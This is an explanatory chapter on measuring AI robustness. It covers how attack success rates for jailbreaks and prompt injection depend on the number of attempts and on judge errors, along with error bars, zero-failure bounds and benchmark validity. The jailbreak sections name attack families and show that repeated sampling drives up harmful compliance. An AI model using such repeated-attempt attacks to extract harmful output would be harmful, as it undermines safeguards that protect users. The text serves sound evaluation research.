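The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Changing K or the judge can change the attack success rate a great deal, even if the system under test stays the same.

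### Two conditions for a fair comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which attack success rates can be compared. The rates must estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and measure them accurately (measurement validity). A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had. A trial that compared three-year survival on both drugs but missed some of the deaths in one group would fail the second.

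Their main example of the first failure is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that its own method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established attack, GCG. But the 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. With 392 independent tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per response would work at least once 98% of the time.

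Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment, collecting 49 responses per request under each of the model's sampling settings. Under most settings, about 20% of individual responses succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the output became more random. So most of the apparent advantage of some settings came from counting a request as a success if any of its responses succeeded.

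Repeating the plain request many times is therefore a demanding baseline. When the group sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests from another study 50 times at a high temperature, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of that study's 17 jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a jailbreak tested with 50 tries should at least beat 50 tries of the plain request.

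Attacks also have settings of their own. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack with 36 combinations of settings on 100 requests:

| Model | Best setting | Average over settings | At least one setting succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

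A paper could report any of the three columns as "the attack success rate". Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three, along with the gap between the best and the average divided by the best, which is 0.80 for Mistral-7B.

That gap depends on which settings the tester includes. On Mistral-7B, six of the 36 settings averaged 66% and the other 30 averaged 6%. If the tester had included only those six, the gap would be 0.19. By the paper's definition, those six leave the text of the request unchanged, so the model may have produced much of the 81% by answering plain requests. In the last column, the attacker also gets 36 tries. Repeating the best setting 36 times would show how much of the rise to 100% comes from varying the settings rather than from trying repeatedly.

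### Success as a curve over attempts

The number of attempts can take the place of perturbation size on the horizontal axis. If request i has a chance pᵢ of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the height of the curve at K attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^K\right)$$

At K = 1 this is just the average chance. Beyond that, the curve depends on how the chances are spread over the requests. Here are three invented systems, each with a single-attempt rate of 1%:

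| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | A tenth of requests have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% of requests always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 1% |

A test that makes only one attempt per request can't distinguish the first system from the third. With enough attempts, an attacker can get the first system to comply with almost any harmful request. The third complies with only the same few harmful requests, but does so for everyone on the first try, so its developer can find those requests quickly and work on them.

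Real curves of success rate against number of attempts differ in shape, and they can cross. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks with 159 requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other.

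Running a thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Feng and colleagues also predict the success rate after many attempts from the results of fewer. The simplest method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula above, gives predictions that are too low. For example, a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% probability of showing no success in 100 attempts. The formula would then predict that the request never succeeds, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

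Feng and colleagues instead assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate its first parameter, α, from the spread of successes across requests, and extend the curve from n attempts to N:

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the measured rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

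With a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the predicted curve always climbs towards 100%, even for systems like the last two in the table, which refuse some requests every time. The method is therefore safer for extending a measured curve a little than for predicting the success rate after a million attempts.

Developers have begun to publish how attack success rates change with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the system reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, it was 0% even after 200 attempts. If every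 attempt in every case had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate in the graphical interface without safeguards would have passed 99% within 30 attempts. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, or the attempts must have been related.

### How judge errors distort the rate

The second condition, measurement validity, can fail because of the requests used. The 160 requests in the baseline experiment were supposed to break the usage policies of AI companies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the "political activities" category against OpenAI's policy of the time. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests isn't evidence that a model is unsafe.

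It can also fail at the judge. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. For one response per request, the expected result is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate}\times\text{TPR} + (1-\text{true rate})\times\text{FPR}$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 0.50. The judge is 80% accurate on both:

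| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

B looks considerably less safe, only because the judge accepts its responses more readily. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does equal accuracy. The tester needs both error rates for each system, and can then solve for the true rate:

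$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For A this gives 0.30/0.60 and for B also 0.30/0.60, so both return to 0.50.

False positives matter most when successful attacks are rare. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a true attack success rate of 1% appears as 5.9%. A safeguard that stopped every attack would lower the observed rate only to 5%, and might look nearly useless.

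Measured robust accuracy on images is an upper bound on the true value. An attack success rate can be too low because the search was weak, or too high because the judge counted failed attacks as successes, so it isn't a bound in either direction unless someone checks the successes.

### Eight attacks and three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much these choices matter in practice. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 requests, which makes 150 cases per attack. They used three judges. The first counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is and gives zero for a refusal. These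 are the average success rates for four of the attacks:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The first attack in the table ranks first of eight under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request in English. Such responses contain neither a refusal phrase nor any help, so the 2.7% is probably much closer to the truth than the 96.0%.

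The third judge accepted 56 of DeepInception's 150 cases and the classifier accepted none, so the third judge is not simply the strictest. No one had checked this version of the judge against human labels. Qwen3-30B was also used in carrying out PAP, the attack it then ranked first. But it was used in PAIR too, which it ranked only sixth, so there is no clear sign that it was biased towards attacks it was used in.

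Changing the number of attempts allowed reversed another ranking. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, an attack called Rewriting had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception had 32%. Rewriting had been allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each up to five, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The change also cut Rewriting's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain all of the drop in its success rate. Even with equal numbers of responses, effort can differ, since some attacks make many extra calls to other models.

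A third experiment used no attack. Llama 2 had refused all 50 plain requests when asked once. Nguyen and colleagues then collected 100 responses to each request at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. The researchers' own informal reading put it at about 42%. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Still, repeated sampling alone produced a large increase from zero, even by the lowest estimate.

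These are small models, two of them from 2023, and the researchers ran the full experiment only once, so the exact percentages won't apply to current systems. The reversals are still a reason to be cautious about any ranking based on one judge and one attempt limit.

### How accurate the judges are

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Each set came from the developers of one of the judges, which may have favored that judge, but JADES did best on both, so this can't fully explain its results.

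*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. Every response had already passed another automated judge, yet people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. This filtering removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left the responses that judges are most likely to misclassify. The near-chance result therefore applies only to these harder responses, not to everything an attack produces.

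As with sepsis alerts, the share of accepted responses that are real successes also depends on how common real successes are. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, that share is about 95% if half of all responses are real successes. It falls to about 15% if only one in 100 is, as can happen when an attack makes thousands of attempts.

A judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes would report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 independent attempts at each, even if no attack worked. If the measured success rate rises with the number of attempts, the judge's mistakes may therefore account for part of the rise.

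Judge errors affect repeated sampling more than other attacks. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate was Best-of-N, which draws a very large number of responses. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of responses the judge accepted that people also confirmed. The attack that had taken the lead by the 15th attempt in the test by Feng and colleagues also uses repeated sampling, so judge errors may account for some of its lead. Adding more judges doesn't reliably fix the problem, because on some requests all four judges agreed with each other and disagreed with people.

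Some judges also give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) collected ten verdicts per response instead of one and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. With the judge's temperature at zero, the number of verdicts made no difference, so the judge's randomness caused the fall. The test had only ten requests, and requiring unanimity is strict, since a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time would get ten "harmful" verdicts only 35% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct.

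### What a comparable report must fix

Two success rates are comparable only if the same choices lie behind both, or if the report measures the effect of any difference. Those choices are:

- The system: model version, date, system prompt, sampling settings and safeguards. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it.
- The requests, and the policy under which an answer would count as harmful.
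- The meaning of success. Not refusing, giving usable help and breaking a policy are different standards.
- The attempts: how many responses per request, when the search stops, and how much computing the attack uses besides.
- The count: single responses, requests with at least one success, or the best setting.
- The judge: its version, instructions, temperature and threshold, with error rates for each system and each attack.

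The judge's error rates have to come from human labels on a sample of both accepted and rejected responses. Labeling only accepted responses reveals false positives but not successful attacks that the judge rejected. If the judge also guided the attack, a different judge should do the final scoring, because the attack may have found responses that only the first judge would accept.

Every attack needs a baseline of plain requests with the same number of attempts. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a comparison of safeguards should also include how often each system answers harmless requests.

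Red teaming, in which people or programs probe a system for failures, is often exploratory and can be useful without supporting comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe its results as a kind of existence proof. One confirmed case in which an assistant reveals a customer's records refutes the claim that it never does, and gives the developer a specific failure to fix. Exploration can also find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to put in a test set. But if one team finds twelve failures in system A and another finds five in system B, we can't tell from these counts whether A is less safe or its testers had more time.

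## Sample sizes and error bars

A model that answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly could easily have scored 78% or 82% on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. The standard error measures how far a score typically moves for this reason. For a score p on n independent questions, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 1.26 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so the result is 80% ± 2.5 points. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

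Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error with every score. But the formula is unreliable for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula even gives a standard error of zero. One of their recommended replacements is the Wilson interval:

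$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For a model with 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

### A fall from 80% to 77%

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 77% when a tester adds typos to the questions. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

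$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

or 1.84 points. The fall would be 3.0 ± 3.6 points, which could be chance.

Usually, though, the tester uses the same questions with and without typos and can compare each answer with its own original. If w answers change from right to wrong and r from wrong to right, then

$$\text{drop} = \frac{w-r}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{w+r}{n} - \text{drop}^2\right)}$$

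With 60 newly wrong and 30 newly right answers, the standard error is 0.94 points and the fall is 3.0 ± 1.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fewer answers change, the more precise the comparison:

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 3.0 points | ± 1.1 |
| 60 | 30 | 3.0 points | ± 1.9 |
| 150 | 120 | 3.0 points | ± 3.2 |
| 184 | 154 | 3.0 points | ± 3.6 |

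The last row shows what to expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated, and its interval matches the unpaired one. Readers can't tell from the two accuracies alone which row applies, so a report should give both counts.

Pairing also helps when comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by at least 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, or 8 points for a paired test. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers this minimum to between 2 and 4 points.

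A tester can estimate the necessary number of questions beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of size δ, Miller's formula simplifies to

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where V is the variance of the change per question, roughly the share of answers that change. If 9% change, it takes about 780 questions to detect a 3-point fall and about 7,100 to detect a 1-point fall. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, recommends such a calculation where possible, and asks evaluators to report intervals or standard errors.

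### Altered versions of one question

Ten altered versions of each of 100 questions make 1,000 items, but not 1,000 independent ones. A model that can't solve one version of a problem usually can't solve the others either. With m versions per question, the standard error of the score grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between results on two versions of the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the interval of ± 2.5 points becomes ± 5.8. If all ten versions always give the same result, the test is worth only 100 questions and the interval is ± 7.8.

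MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found that its correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated as if all 2,500 items were independent. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.

One way to get a correct interval is to resample by original question, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 original questions at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
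2. For each draw, keep the model's results on the original and on all its altered versions.
3. Calculate the fall in accuracy.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the falls is the interval.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resamples this way in a test with six paraphrases of each question. As an easy check on the whole analysis, Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model and should show no difference. Resampling and Miller's formula for related questions both tend to give intervals that are too narrow when samples are small, so neither can make up for having very few original questions.

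### The worst of ten perturbations

Testers often try many perturbations and report the most harmful one. This exaggerates the harm, because the perturbation with the largest measured drop is likely to have had bad luck too. Suppose K perturbations do nothing at all, and each measured drop has an independent error with a standard error of 0.94 points. The largest apparent drop then averages

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)] \times \text{SE}$$

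where each Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. For ten perturbations the first factor is 1.54, so the largest drop averages about 1.4 points. For 100 perturbations it averages 2.4. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies the same formula to developers who test many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

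The bias is smaller when the perturbations' true effects differ, because the one that looks worst is then more likely to be truly harmful. Under a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), if the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst of ten is overstated by about 0.6 points. Comparing all ten with a single unaltered run also reduces the bias, because any luck in that run affects all ten drops equally, but that luck can still make all ten too large or too small.

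An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that someone chose the comparison in advance. With ten harmless perturbations, there is a 22% chance that at least one shows a significant drop. Three remedies are available:

- Choose the worst perturbation on half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half.
- Raise the threshold. For ten comparisons, the Bonferroni correction raises it from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, or 2.6 points here. The 3-point fall would still pass.
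- Bootstrap the maximum, a method that *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) describes in work on worst-group accuracy. The tester resamples the questions, subtracts each perturbation's measured drop so that all true effects are zero, and records the largest remaining drop. Many repetitions show how large a drop chance alone produces.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) finds that ranking several models requires both a correction for multiple comparisons and paired analysis.

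Worst-case accuracy over ten versions of each question has a similar bias if the model's answers vary from run to run. A model with a 2% chance of answering wrongly on each attempt will fail at least one of ten attempts 18% of the time, even if the alterations have no effect. As with jailbreaks, the fair baseline is worst-case accuracy over the same number of runs of the unaltered question.

### Items, runs, seeds and judges

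An error bar can cover several kinds of variation, and the claim determines which ones it needs.

| Source of variation | What reduces it | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | More items | The model will do as well on other items of this kind |
| Repeated runs | More answers per item | Any claim about a system whose answers vary |
| Training seeds | More training runs | One training method gives more robust models than another |
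| Judges | More judges, or checks against human labels | The result doesn't depend on who did the scoring |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A company that needs a chatbot to answer 50 particular safety questions correctly can ignore variation between questions, because only those 50 matter. Most robustness claims are about the wider set, so they need to account for that variation.

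Rerunning a test on the same items can't show how much the results depend on the choice of items. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents, has 89 tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard cover only the variation between reruns of those tasks. Four of 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other were clearly different by those intervals, but none were when Messing also included variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents.

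Repeated answers do help with noise inside each item. If each of n items gets K answers, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling more can cut it by at most two thirds. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the system under test. It can also increase the variation between questions, since the model may always answer a question correctly that it used to get right 60% of the time.

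A training seed affects many test items at once, so a larger test set doesn't average out its effect. In the experiment with fifty copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on pixelated photographs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds. With 50,000 photographs, the standard error from the choice of photographs is about 0.2 points. Someone comparing two training methods with five seeds each would need a difference of about 3.5 points to rule out chance. The variation between seeds doesn't matter when deciding whether to use one particular trained network.

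The choice of judge can be the largest source of variation in scores. Messing analysed 141 responses from a safety test with three model judges, and differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 44% of the variance. Disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 17%, and the wording of the judges' prompt for less than 0.5%. Adding more items doesn't remove this variation. In a simulation using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around one judge's result.

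Kaplan reports that most of the noise came from the tested model and little from the judge. The two findings are compatible because Kaplan used the same judge before and after changing the model, so a consistently strict judge would lower both scores equally. This helps when measuring a drop in score, provided the change to the model doesn't affect the judge's error rates.

### Ten fewer right answers out of 175

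In the medical study by Gu and colleagues, reordering the answer options lowered GPT-5's score from 66 correct answers to 56 when the images were withheld. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the drop is 5.7 ± 10 percentage points, so the two accuracies alone are no evidence of a real effect. With images, reordering raised the score by 4.6 ± 9.7 points, which is equally uncertain.

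A paired analysis could change this. If 10 answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the fall would be 5.7 ± 3.4 points. If 20 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, it would be 5.7 ± 6.1 points. The wider interval is more plausible, because a model that is partly guessing probably changes many answers when the options change position.

Other models also did worse without images, with Gemini 2.5 Pro losing 4.0 points and o3 losing 6.3. This makes a real effect somewhat more likely, but the models answered the same 175 questions, so their results aren't independent. Reordering the options in several ways and resampling by question would better show whether the effect is real.

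A small test can still detect a large effect. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options, GPT-5's score without images fell by 17.7 points. Even the unpaired interval, ± 9.3 points, excludes zero by a wide margin.

### No failures in 300 trials

A safety test often ends with no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

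$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three approximates how high a failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a drug may have side effects even if a trial finds none.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight sets of harmful prompts. Here are three of them:

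| Test | Prompts | Upper limit after no failures | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| Largest of the eight | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

A system that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass AdvBench more often than not, yet with a million requests a day it would fail about 1,000 times daily. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

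The 1% limit on the failure rate assumes that the 300 trials are independent. If they are ten paraphrases each of 30 requests, and the paraphrases of a request always succeed or fail together, the limit is 9.5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that the tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance. Anyone who starts again after each failure will eventually get 300 trials in a row without one, even from a bad system. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

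### Estimating rarer failures

When a test finds no failures, direct sampling gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no useful lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that getting a lower limit above zero can take an enormous number of samples. Searching for failures doesn't provide that limit either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability, since a search deliberately looks in unusual places.

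Some newer methods sample more heavily where failures seem likely, then correct for having done so. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model partway through its answers, use its internal activity to judge which partial answers are most likely to end in a failure, and spend more of the sampling budget on continuing those. They weight each continuation so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimated failure rate. For example, if one partial answer is split into four copies, each copy counts for a quarter as much. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

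*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over many more prompts. This can give a warning before any failure has occurred. But the forecast assumes that the worst prompts in the sample follow the same pattern as the worst prompts users will write, and a new kind of request could break that pattern.

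## Judging what a robustness result supports

A test with computer-generated fog directly measures only how well a model performs on images with computer-generated fog, however narrow the error bars. Testers usually care about something else, such as real fog, a new camera or an attacker. To draw conclusions about those, they need evidence that results on one test predict results on another.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

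In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificial changes correlates with robustness on ImageNetV2. From their 204 ImageNet models, they used those with a robustness technique or extra training data, and measured each model's effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts). The correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Even the 0.24 correlation means that one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

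A few individual tests predicted more. Models that did well under brightness changes or Gaussian blur tended to do somewhat better on new datasets, and models that resisted attacks tended to do better on neighbouring video frames. But models trained on brightness changes or blur gained little on new datasets, so developers can't rely on training against artificial changes to make a model robust to natural ones. The ImageNetV2 correlations may be low partly because effective robustness varies little there, which leaves little for any measure to predict.

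*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes the conclusion with results on ImageNet-R, the set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions:

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| About ten times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
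| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

DeepAugment runs each training picture through an image-processing network while randomly altering that network's internal calculations. Combined with AugMix, it cut error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points without improving accuracy on photographs, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues confirmed this, measuring the combination's effective robustness at +11.2 points. They found up to +29.1 for models with far more training data, though some of those models had trained on Instagram pictures, which include renditions.

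The same methods helped little when the country changed. Models trained to classify shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico made roughly twice as many errors in France, whichever augmentation they had trained with. Augmentation mostly changes textures and fine detail, as a drawing does, whereas French shops differ in their architecture. So artificial changes can help with some natural shifts, but a gain on drawings is no reason to expect a gain on images from another country.

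A more favourable result comes from models that label every pixel of a street scene. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared scores on artificial corruptions with scores on photographs of real bad weather and darkness:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
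| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are, on average, a reliable proxy for real ones. The results for individual corruptions give weaker support, since artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The scores are also not adjusted for performance on clean data.

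That adjustment makes a large difference in Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, which covers over 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of training and shifted datasets. Accuracy on corrupted images correlated strongly with accuracy on naturally shifted data, but it added little to what clean accuracy already predicted, and accuracy under attack added almost nothing. The best predictor was accuracy on other naturally shifted data. A tester who can get pictures from a second hospital should therefore use them to predict results at a third, instead of blurring pictures from the first.

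Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods and found that methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others. This is compatible with the weak correlations above, because a method can help across shifts just by making models more accurate in general.

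### Five reliability scores for 500 models

At Stanford, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) compared a wider range of properties in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*. They gave over 500 models five scores each:

- accuracy on familiar data
- the share of that accuracy retained under three distribution shifts
- the share retained under attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255
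- calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy
- detection of inputs unlike anything in the training data

The models classified wildlife photographs, satellite images or tissue samples. For each pair of scores, the group calculated R², the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Four of the ten pairs:

| Pair of scores | Wildlife | Satellite | Tissue |
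|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts and attacks | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shifts and calibration | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Familiar accuracy and attacks | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Familiar accuracy and calibration | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Most of the 30 values were below 0.2. A model's score under distribution shift gave practically no information about its score under attack, so a company that has tested only one can't claim robustness to the other.

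Before calculating R², Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training approach and subtracted each group's average. The table therefore shows whether two scores are correlated among models with similar training. It can't show whether a technique raises several scores at once, as some did. Models that started from pre-trained weights did better under distribution shift, were better calibrated and were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. On an overall score from 0 to 1, the average of the five, the best pre-trained models beat the best ordinary ones by about 0.08, and the best ensembles, which combine several models, beat the best ordinary ones by about 0.12. Both figures compare the best model in each group, which favours groups with more models.

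Pre-training did not reliably help against attacks; only adversarial training did. On tissue images, the pre-trained models' poor scores under attack lowered their overall score. A summary from CSET, the Georgetown University policy centre that funded the study, therefore overstates the result in saying that pre-training improved all the reliability metrics. The summary still gives regulators sound advice, which is to decide which properties matter for each use instead of writing a single technical test for reliability.

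### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

Even tests of the same property can rank methods differently. A spurious correlation is a misleading clue that goes with the right label in most of the training data, such as water behind a seabird. Many benchmarks use worst-group accuracy to score methods meant to stop models from relying on such clues. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best of 22 methods on one benchmark, Waterbirds, was the second worst on another, NICO++. The methods' scores were about equally spread out on both, so the disagreement doesn't come from one benchmark being too easy to separate the methods.

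Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

1. Ordinary training fails on it, in the sense that accuracy differs between groups. Otherwise there is no problem for a method to solve.
2. It separates methods by giving them different scores.
3. It agrees with benchmarks that pose a similar problem, and agrees less with those that don't.

The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model normally and another with extra weight on small groups, then compare how well each predicts the correct labels in the worst group:

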